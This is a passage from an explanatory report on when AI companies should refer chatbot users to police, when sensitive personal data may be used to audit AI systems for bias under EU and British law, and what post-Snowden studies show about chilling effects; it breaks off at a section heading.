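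OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been in custody by late June, so OpenAI referred him before the quarter the case was meant to illustrate.

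His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If the lawyer is right, the case gives an idea of how much harm a false alarm can do. The result of the earlier calculation depended heavily on whether a false report did 1 unit of harm or 100, and 54 days in jail is closer to 100. If the man did mean to kill his son, the referral may have saved the child's life.

The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Sharing as little as possible normally protects the user, but here it may have removed context that could help him, such as whether the chatbot introduced an idea or treated the exchange as fiction. A company could send the police a short extract and preserve the whole conversation so the defence can obtain it later.

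The second link led to a Florida television station's report on a cyberstalking case. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he was under arrest by mid-August. A named victim and a detailed plan would have met even the June 2025 criteria.

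OpenAI's regular statistics count only government requests, so they exclude these referrals. In the second half of 2025, agencies made ten emergency requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. The referral figures cover a different period, and a request can fail because OpenAI holds no relevant data. Even so, OpenAI now appears to send police far more on its own judgement that a case is urgent than in response to their emergency requests.

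The company has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It has not committed to including the number of referrals by country, and Rijo notes that the company alone will decide which findings are "meaningful".

### The woman who used Claude as a diary

Anthropic's best-known referral began at 5.10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right away. At 1.07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives these details from the arrest report.

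Anthropic's software flagged the messages for human review. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) says the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident, and she later said she used AI like a diary. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings. She could face up to 15 years in prison, and IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reports a bond of $10,000.

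The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. By early December, news outlets had reported no plea, verdict or dismissal. The charge is therefore not proof that she intended an attack, and a conviction might not be either, because the offence is making the threat.

On its face, the case for a report was strong. In her messages, the user named a target, said she had a weapon and described the attack as imminent. But she had not carried out the first threat by the time she sent the second message nearly 20 hours later, which supports the diary explanation. Her claim about the new gun counts against it, and the company could not check whether that claim was true. Waiting for a third message would have risked the lives of people at the sheriff's office.

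The prosecution is harder to justify than the report. A threat harms partly by frightening the person who receives it, and nobody at the sheriff's office knew of these messages until Anthropic passed them on. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws on threats apply only if another person received the threat or could have viewed it. Whether text typed to a chatbot qualifies is a separate legal question. If the text only has to be viewable by someone else, the company's own monitoring could help make private writing a crime.

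### Three thresholds in Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's published documents do not reveal which test its reviewers applied. The privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property. The consumer terms set no threshold, because they reserve the right to report users to the police "at our sole discretion". The policy on government requests is the narrowest, with an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

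Dellinger connects the Florida report to that emergency exception. Cheon and colleagues think the exception covers only replies to government requests, but they acknowledge that it can be read differently. The Florida messages would have met all three tests, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic does when the evidence is weaker.

Reports from San Francisco suggest that Anthropic sometimes acts on much less. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the company made at least nine police reports during the year about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats appeared in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The Focal is a small local outlet, so its account needs confirmation, but it cites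 records of the reports.

If the account is right, Anthropic did not always require a threat to be credible when the possible victims were its own employees. An employer has a duty to protect its staff and may know things about a threat that a reviewer cannot see in the chat, but it also has an obvious interest in the case it is judging. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either the Florida referral or a referral over an alleged threat to its chief executive. A published rule would be especially valuable for threats against the company itself, because that is where users have most reason to doubt its neutrality.

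Chatbot companies are referring users to the police more often. *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026) counts the Florida conversation as at least the third to reach the police since August. That count covers only cases that became public, and OpenAI's quarterly figure shows that these are a small part of the total.

### What would justify a referral

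Cheon and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to set conditions for these reports. They start from the privacy theory of contextual integrity, which relies on settled norms, but chatbots are too new to have them. They therefore choose the baseline that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They present this as a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect.

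They then follow a conversation through five stages and ask what changes at each.

1. In the conversation itself, the user writes to the AI model to get a response.
2. At detection, software examines the same words to look for danger.
3. At review, an employee reads them and decides whether to report the user.
4. At referral, the police receive some or all of the conversation, perhaps with account information.
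5. In later use, prosecutors and courts may treat it as evidence for punishment.

Dividing the process this way prevents a company from justifying the last stage on the grounds that little changed since the previous one. In the Florida case, each step was short, but together they led from a private chat message to a felony charge in about four days.

The researchers compare chatbots with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages, but each comparison fits only partly. People confide in a chatbot as they do in a counsellor, but the company has no professional duty of secrecy. The company stores and monitors conversations as a social network does with posts, but users did not write them for others to read. The researchers derive eight criteria from these comparisons and from American disclosure law.

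| Criterion | Condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to occur | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgement | A person decides in good faith from facts in the conversation, and the company has published the deciding factors | Required |
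| Recipient | The police receive only cases of risk to others | Recommended |
| Minimal information | The company discloses what kinds of data it passes on, and passes on only what is necessary | Required |
| Later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user for it | Recommended |
| Notice | The company publishes its procedure beforehand and tells the user after the danger has passed | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

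A report to the police is unjustified unless it meets every required condition. A company may skip a presumptive condition only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. A report that doesn't meet a recommended condition may still be justified, but it gives the user less protection.

The researchers label human review and published deciding factors as "required", although none of the American disclosure rules they compared includes either condition. A company that rejected these conditions would be disagreeing with the researchers' moral judgement, not with an established legal consensus.

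They propose that, after a company reports a user, a judge should have to approve any prosecution of the user for the conversation itself. They base this on an American rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. The judge could ask whether the report met the conditions for referral and whether the user did anything beyond writing. If the police found a bomb, they could use the conversation as evidence of that crime in the ordinary way. The requirement would have applied to the Florida charge, and it would let a company report a frightening message without deciding that its author deserves prosecution.

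### What six companies disclose

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on the first six criteria and the two kinds of notice. They left out later use because it is up to the state. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, and the majority decided the rest.

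| Company | Grounds for disclosure | Must the harm be imminent? | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned violence against others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, but also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Only for some grounds | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and protection of property | Only for some grounds | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No | Not stated |
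| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No | Not stated |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety | No | Not stated |

None of the six companies requires an identifiable target before reporting a user, or discloses which facts would trigger a report. None promises to tell users that it has reported them, although five have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data. If the police investigate a harmless user and close the file without contacting them, that user never finds out about the false alarm and cannot complain.

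Google and xAI do not name the police as a recipient. They refer only to sharing information outside the company or disclosing it to "others". Microsoft is the only company that limits how much it passes on, but the limit appears on a company-wide page that may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot.

The favourable result for OpenAI depends on which of its documents takes precedence. OpenAI's April 2026 safety statement limits police referrals to imminent and credible risks to others. Its privacy policy, updated in September, also allows it to share personal data with governments to protect its property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. If a user described a plan to pay for a subscription with a stolen card, OpenAI could report them to the police under the privacy policy but not under the safety statement.

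The researchers first treated the broad policy as decisive, and all three concluded that OpenAI had not limited its referrals to imminent threats to life or safety. They then decided that the document dealing specifically with referrals should prevail, and all three concluded that OpenAI had limited them in this way. Their agreement shows that they applied each rule consistently, but not which rule is right. OpenAI has not stated which document governs.

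The safety statement is better evidence of what OpenAI normally does, because it describes the actual procedure. But a cautious user should rely on the privacy policy, which better shows what the company has left itself free to do. OpenAI could remove the conflict by adding one sentence to the privacy policy that makes referrals of conversations subject to the safety statement, as Cheon and colleagues recommend.

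The study covers only published documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its terms require. Anthropic used human reviewers in the Florida case, although its documents do not promise that a person will decide. But a company can change an unpublished practice without outsiders noticing.

### Testing the exception to imminence

Cheon and colleagues make a narrow exception for users who reveal concrete preparations but no time or target. They explain it partly by pointing to Tumbler Ridge, where suspending the user's account did not stop the attack.

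The exception probably would not have covered that account. OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning, and the public descriptions mention violent scenarios but no gun purchase or visit to the site. Only someone who has read the conversations can tell whether they contained such preparations. If they did not, a company following these criteria would not have reported the user either. If they did, OpenAI was wrong to require imminence, and the exception would have corrected that mistake.

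OpenAI's current criteria are broader because they do not require evidence of preparation. The company is confident that it would report the account under them, but it is judging with hindsight. Reviewers applying the same standard would also have to report other users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Which of the two standards is better depends on how many such users there are, and OpenAI has not disclosed that number.

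The Florida messages probably do not need the exception, because they named the sheriff's office and an immediate attack. If a reviewer decided that "right now" no longer meant an immediate attack after 20 hours, the new gun would become the main evidence. Buying a gun is a concrete preparation, so the exception could apply, but the reviewer would still have to confirm real intent from two angry messages and their context. Without the sentence about the gun, the messages would be much closer to the angry venting that Cheon and colleagues would leave alone.

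This makes the exception easy to trigger with a false boast. A person who is only venting may well invent a weapon to sound more dangerous. The police can check such a claim and a company usually can't, so the company has a reason to report it and officers have a reason to treat the report as an unverified lead. The exception works best when a user reveals several details that fit together, such as the model of the gun, its price and the date of a visit to the site.

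### Why suicidal users go down another path

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Cheon and colleagues treat this as still in force because the 2026 statement did not withdraw it, and they found no similar limit at the other five companies. Anthropic wants Claude to point suicidal users towards helplines, professionals and trusted people, but its documents do not rule out also reporting them to the police.

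The researchers recommend keeping the police out of these cases because suicide is not a crime in most countries, and because fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. This is a recommendation rather than a requirement because American health-privacy rules let doctors tell the police about a patient at risk of suicide. The police may also be the only people who can reach someone within minutes, which is a reason for having an emergency option but a poor reason for making them the normal recipient of reports.

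Companies have instead built systems that alert people in the user's life. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or app if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Adults can name a trusted contact to be alerted, and OpenAI aims to have a person review each of these alerts within an hour. Meta introduced parental alerts in July 2026. Its staff check every conversation the software flags before Meta sends an alert, and Meta prefers to alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

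When in doubt, Meta alerts the parent. This would be reckless if the report went to the police, but it is easier to defend when it goes to a parent, who is already responsible for the child and can respond by talking to them. The policy still depends on the child being safe at home, and an ambiguous remark is weak grounds for taking that risk.

According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI said when it introduced parental controls for teenagers that it might notify the police of an imminent threat to life if it could not reach a parent. Its general statement that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police therefore seems to have an exception for minors. Cheon and colleagues did not consider this exception because they studied only the route to the police, not the alerts. The order of steps respects necessity because OpenAI first tries to reach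 a parent, who can help with the least force, and turns to the police only when that fails and time is short.

These alert systems are also more open than the referral systems. OpenAI and Meta both disclose which conversations can lead to an alert and that a person checks first. Cheon and colleagues say this proves that companies could be as specific about police referrals. Secrecy is easier to justify for those referrals, because an attacker who knows the exact criteria can avoid them, but that risk does not justify withholding who decides, what kinds of fact matter and how much of a conversation the company hands over.

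Separating the two routes has its own risk, because some people intend to kill others and then themselves. The Tumbler Ridge attacker did both. A reviewer who sends a suicidal user only a helpline number may overlook anyone the user plans to kill first, so someone has to check for danger to others before the company decides to keep the police out of a suicide case.

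## When sensitive personal data may be used to audit an AI system for bias

An employer that checks its recruitment software for ethnic bias needs to know its applicants' ethnicity. Unlike users whom a company reports to the police, these people have written nothing alarming and have only applied for a job. Employers often don't know their applicants' ethnicity, as the legal researchers van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits employers from collecting this information. *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), by the same researchers, examined whether European law needed a new exception for such checks.

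### Why deleting the sensitive field does not remove the bias

An employer's software can be biased against an ethnic group even if it is never given anyone's ethnicity, because other data can act as a proxy, carrying much of the same information. Postal codes are a common proxy because people of the same ethnicity often live near each other. Insurers use even finer details. In *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, Van Bekkum (2026) reports that a Dutch consumer organisation found in 2015 that people at number 11A could pay a different price for car insurance from people at 11B.

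*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives a fictional example based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses software to find students who falsely claim to have moved out. The software's only inputs are the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home.

Suppose that half of minority students but only a fifth of other students live within five kilometres of their parents, and that cheating is equally common in both groups. If the software selects everyone within five kilometres for investigation, an honest minority student is two and a half times as likely to be investigated as any other honest student. The agency never recorded anyone's ethnicity, so it can't see this difference in its records. It could remove distance from the software, but without ethnicity data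 it would have no reason to suspect distance rather than age. A system that uses thousands of variables can also combine several that look harmless separately into a proxy for ethnicity.

The agency has to judge whether the circumstances justify a gap before concluding that the software discriminates unlawfully. Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give different statistical measures of fairness.

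### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 prohibits organisations from using data about ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. EU discrimination law protects six characteristics. The ban covers four of them (ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation) but not age or gender, so an employer can test for bias against women or older applicants much more easily than for bias against disabled applicants.

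Explicit consent lifts the ban on using sensitive personal data, but only if the person gives it freely. Job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, in which case their consent is not valid even if they all tick the box.

Article 9 also allows an exception for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for one. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. Fighting discrimination is a substantial public interest, but van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that created an exception for correcting bias in AI. The EU created one in Article 10(5) of its 2024 AI Act.

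### The conditions of the AI Act

Article 10(5) applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or law enforcement. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. The Act requires these providers to examine their data for bias, and Article 10(5) let them use sensitive data for this "to the extent that it is strictly necessary", the EU court's usual standard for intrusions into private data. Under this standard, a provider that can find the bias with 2,000 people's records cannot justify collecting a million.

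The provider must also meet six conditions, which the EU has since moved to a new article without changing their substance:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Other data first | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively |
| Re-use and security | Technical limits prevent re-use, and security is state of the art, including the replacement of names with codes |
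| Access | Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access |
| Sharing | No other party receives the data or gains access to it |
| Deletion | The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner |
| Records | The provider records why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do |

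The first condition requires a provider to look for a milder measure. Because of the word "effectively", the provider need not settle for a substitute that would miss the bias. The text does not explicitly require the provider to run a test on other data first, but one that never tried would struggle to write the explanation that the last condition requires.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist for recruitment software. The checklist includes whether logs record every access to the data, so that the provider can detect unauthorised viewing, and whether anyone can verify that the data has been deleted. According to *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), an employer that collected ethnicity data to correct a bias and then used it for something else would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

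The deletion rule protects people against later misuse but also has drawbacks for them. Retraining can bring a bias back, and the provider then has to collect the data again. A rejected applicant who sues may also find that the best evidence of discrimination no longer exists.

Van Bekkum found the exception narrow in other ways. It did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else has built. On van Bekkum's reading, it covered biases in the data sets used for development, but not biases in the finished model or those that appear when somebody uses the system in a new setting. It also did not cover systems outside the high-risk list. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the dating app Breeze had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Its developer needed the exception to do this, but could not use it because a dating app isn't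 high-risk.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed a wider exception in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The AI part of the package became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a.

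Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and adds a second one for deployers of those systems, and for providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Breeze's developer or a car insurer could now rely on this second permission. Anyone who does so must meet the same six conditions, and the biases they look for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The second permission does not mention data sets, so a deployer can probably use it to test the decisions a system makes in practice.

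In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the draft's extension in principle, because a biased system may endanger more people than testing it for bias does. The draft required the use of sensitive data to be "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else, but the regulators wanted strict necessity for all. They also asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such data, and for clarity about whether those newly covered had to test for bias.

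The final text meets these three requests. It requires strict necessity throughout, gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, and states that the newcomers are not obliged to look for bias.

The regulators' other main request was for a severity threshold. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to allow sensitive data only where the risk of harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". Article 4a does not contain those words. It lists kinds of harm but sets no minimum degree, and "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could be slight. The strict necessity test does not set a minimum either, because it concerns whether the data is needed to find the bias, and even a trivial bias may be impossible to find without the data.

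The permission also took effect before the duty it was meant to support. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, now apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company may use sensitive data to check its recruitment software for bias, but this part of the AI Act doesn't require the check. Discrimination law already applies, but a victim who sues often can't access the data that would prove the case.

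A separate proposal, not yet law in early December 2026, would amend the GDPR itself. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October. Their version would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy group noyb claims in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". The dispute is mainly about training AI, but it also affects audits. If companies can use sensitive data more easily to develop their products, they will have less reason to accept the six conditions for using it to look for bias.

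### Britain's equality-monitoring condition

British law has contained a broader permission since the Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation may use data about ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation if this is necessary to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. The permission applies whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. The organisation has no specific duty to try synthetic data first or to delete the data as soon as it has corrected a bias, although the ordinary rules against keeping data too long still apply.

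The British safeguards mainly protect the individual. The organisation may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and may not rely on the permission if the use is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can demand in writing that the organisation stop using their data for this purpose. The organisation must also keep a policy document that explains how it complies.

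Many British employers already ask applicants to fill in an equality-monitoring form, so the data needed to audit recruitment software may exist. German and Dutch employers usually have no such data. The British rule is therefore better suited to routine checks, while the EU has stricter conditions on access, sharing and deletion. The ban on using the data for decisions about individuals is worth copying in any legal system, because it separates auditing the software from judging the people in the data.

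### How many people an audit needs

Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 10 percent of suitable applicants from the majority and 15 percent of those from a minority. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when there is none. With equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683.

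The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false result, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. The terms in brackets after them measure how much the two error rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps take many more people to detect. If the software wrongly rejected 20 percent of the minority instead of 15, the auditor would need only 196 people per group.

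When a minority is small, a random sample of real applicants contains many more majority members, so the auditor knows the majority's error rate almost exactly. The auditor therefore needs fewer minority members than if the groups were equal in size, but the whole sample still has to be much larger.

| Minority's share of suitable applicants | Minority members needed | Total random sample |
|---|---|---|
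| 50% | 683 | 1,366 |
| 10% | 432 | 4,320 |
| 2% | 406 | 20,300 |
| 0.5% | 402 | 80,400 |

An employer with 5,000 suitable applicants would have only 100 from a minority that makes up 2 percent of them. It would have about a 28 percent chance of detecting the gap. Even if it observed an error rate of 15 percent in this group, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 22 percent. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the software is fair.

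The auditor could sample the minority more heavily, but would first need to know who belongs to it. Also, only suitable applicants count toward the sample, so if one in five is suitable, the auditor needs five times as many applications.

The arithmetic makes strict necessity harder to apply. Collecting as little data as possible is normally a safeguard, but an audit that is too small intrudes on people's privacy without finding the discrimination that justified the intrusion. For a small minority, an employer may need data on every member it can find. Employers that use the same software could instead combine their results. Five employers with 100 minority applicants each would together have enough data. They could exchange only the numbers of applicants and errors in each group, which would avoid breaching the condition against sharing individual records.

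### Less intrusive substitutes

Organisations can guess group membership from names and addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 15 percent for a group that makes up 2 percent of the population and 10 percent for everyone else. If only 60 percent of the people whom software labels as members of the minority belong to it, the measured error rate for the labelled group is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percent, so a gap of 5 points looks like one of 3. The auditor then needs about 1,000 people with the minority label instead of 406.

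This calculation assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to how the recruitment software treats people. If the software reacts to foreign-sounding names, the people with the most recognisable names are both the easiest to label and the most likely to be treated worse, so the measured gap may be too large. Article 9 also still applies when ethnicity is guessed. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU court held that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is sensitive data. Guessing also records an ethnicity for people who never stated one, and the record is sometimes wrong.

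An auditor can look for bias without labels for sensitive characteristics. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a tool that sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics and looks for clusters that the system treats worse. When applied to the software that the Dutch student finance agency used to look for grant fraud, the tool highlighted disparities already known to affect students with a non-European migration background. This is encouraging, but when disparities are not already known, somebody has to find out whether a cluster of badly treated people reflects ethnicity, income or a legitimate difference. The tool is most useful for deciding whether to run a test with sensitive data.

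Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. An auditor can invent two identical CVs, give them names typical of different groups and see whether the software treats them differently. This test affects nobody's privacy and detects a direct reaction to names. Synthetic data is much worse for detecting proxies for ethnicity, such as postal codes or career gaps, because the auditor can reproduce how these relate to ethnicity among real applicants only if someone has already collected the real data.

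Labels from volunteers are more accurate than guesses, and consent is more likely to be valid if the request is separate from any application. But if only a quarter of people agree, the employer in the 2 percent example has to ask about 81,000 suitable applicants instead of 20,300. People who have experienced discrimination may also be more or less willing to answer than others, which would distort the result.

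A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could hold the ethnicity data and tell the employer only the error rate for each group. But read literally, the AI Act's condition on sharing prevents an employer from sending ethnicity data to an independent auditor. Sending the employer's decisions to an office that already has the ethnicity data is safer, but that office needs its own legal basis, because Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers.

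Encrypted computation reduces the trust that people have to place in any single organisation. In one version, each applicant's device records a 1 if the applicant belongs to the minority and a 0 otherwise. It then splits that number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 738 and −737 for a 1, and sends each to a different organisation. Each organisation adds up its numbers for the applicants whom the software wrongly rejected. The sum of the two totals is the number of minority members among those applicants, but neither organisation learns whether any particular applicant belongs to the minority.

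This protection fails if the two organisations collude or if the group is so small that the total identifies someone. Applicants also still have to answer the question. The employer learns that a gap exists but can't examine individual cases to find the cause, so correcting the bias may take further tests. *Fairness versus Privacy* calls the privacy-preserving alternatives understudied, which makes it hard for an employer to show whether any of them would have been effective.

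### Undetected discrimination, leaks and loopholes

People who favour a permission argue that organisations cannot correct discrimination they cannot measure. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list this among the arguments for an exception, along with the argument that an exception fits "non-discrimination by design", which means preventing discrimination while building a system. The recruitment example can support the case for a permission. If the software assesses a million suitable applicants, 20,000 of them belong to the 2 percent minority, and the 5-point gap means 1,000 extra wrongful rejections. An audit that prevented these would need to hold data on the ethnicity of about 20,300 people for a few weeks.

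Opponents can reply that the 1,000 rejections are a prediction, while any copy of the data can leak as soon as it exists. The danger is greatest for small minorities, whom the audit is meant to protect, because their members are easiest to identify. Governments can also misuse such data. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

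The fear of a loophole has grown now that the permission covers every AI system. A company could claim to be looking for bias and collect sensitive data to learn things it already wanted to know about its customers. The six conditions prohibit this, but outsiders can't easily detect a breach, because the company judges for itself whether it needs the data and a regulator may not see its reasons until something has gone wrong. The EDPB and EDPS sensibly insist that data protection authorities should supervise these uses, but an authority can only investigate a use it knows about. Requiring companies to notify the authority before collecting the data would help, and would be little burden on honest ones.

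The regulators' phrase "sufficiently serious" works better if it refers to what the system decides rather than to the severity of the bias, which nobody knows until after the test. An error in recruitment or public benefits can deprive someone of a livelihood, so the possibility of bias is enough to justify an audit with strong safeguards. For software that recommends films, even a large bias would rarely justify asking viewers about their religion. Breeze falls between these cases, and the choice of method matters more there. If the app can test for bias with volunteers, it does not need to collect every user's ethnicity.

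Article 4a removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to find bias in their own systems, but lowering the threshold will not give other companies a reason to test. A company that measures a gap between groups creates evidence that a court could later use against it, and outside the high-risk rules it can avoid that risk by not testing.

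## What thresholds set too low or too high have cost

Researchers and official inquiries have studied the harms of setting severity thresholds too low or too high, but the quality of their evidence varies widely. Many of these harms go uncounted. For example, an employer that never tests its hiring software for bias doesn't know how many applicants it wrongly rejected.

### What people stopped reading after Snowden

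In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The documents described a programme for obtaining users' data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. Because the public now knew about surveillance that had been going on for years, researchers could look for a chilling effect, in which people avoid something lawful because somebody may be watching.

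Penney (*Chilling Effects*, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell by about a fifth after the June 2013 disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Because that comparison ignores existing trends, Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures and measured the drop between them. That drop was over 30 percent, or just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, whose views had soared during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, views grew by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

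Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 percent at the same time, so fear of surveillance can explain at most about 10 percentage points of the drop. Penney's comparison groups give mixed support for attributing those 10 points to surveillance. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, fell by only 2 percent. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 19 percent in one version of the analysis, compared with 26 percent for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. Penney sees no real effect in the security group because its fall was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two groups differed. Correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months strengthens Penney's case, because it cut the security group's fall to 7 percent and left the terrorism group's at 25 percent. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 is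 another complication, because it may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term, including on how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government. In the 2015 version of the paper, searches for terms with above-average ratings for government trouble fell by roughly 10 percent after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation. The fall also remained after they controlled for news coverage. Its size is less certain, since Penney gives it as 5 percent.

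Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them in trouble with a friend. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker gives "eating disorder" as an example of a personally sensitive term. This finding is more relevant to chatbots than the one about terrorism, because some of those searches probably came from people who needed help.

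Survey results are less consistent. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28 percent of the American members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. But Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, also cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which about 71 percent believed the government was monitoring them and 89 percent said they had not changed what they did online. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to answer the PEN survey, and people in either survey may have misjudged their own behaviour. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, a later paper by Penney, acknowledges significant gaps in the evidence.

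### From search engines to chatbots

The Snowden studies apply only partly to chatbots. A conversation can reveal an illness, an affair or a plan, so fear of exposure might deter chatbot users more than it deterred encyclopedia readers. But the Snowden documents were front-page news for months, while many chatbot users have probably never read a notice about police referrals, and a policy can't deter people who don't know about it.

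Neither study could follow individuals, so a fall in views or searches may partly reflect people who looked elsewhere. Worried chatbot users can likewise switch to another provider or run a model on their own computer. If some of the users who leave are planning violence, the company loses its chance to detect them.

The size of a chilling effect is also a poor guide to its harm. Someone who decides not to read about nuclear enrichment usually loses little, but a suicidal person who decides not to tell a chatbot how they feel may miss a suggestion to call a helpline, and may have nobody else to tell.

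Direct evidence about chatbots is scarce. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tran and colleagues, who found that users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. The study measured attitudes, and people often don't act according to their stated views on privacy. There is still no before-and-after study like Penney's for chatbots. OpenAI could attempt one, because it already estimates the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning each week. It could check whether that share fell when its police referrals became widely known, though it would have to separate any effect from changes in its detector and its users.

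### Alerts in American schools

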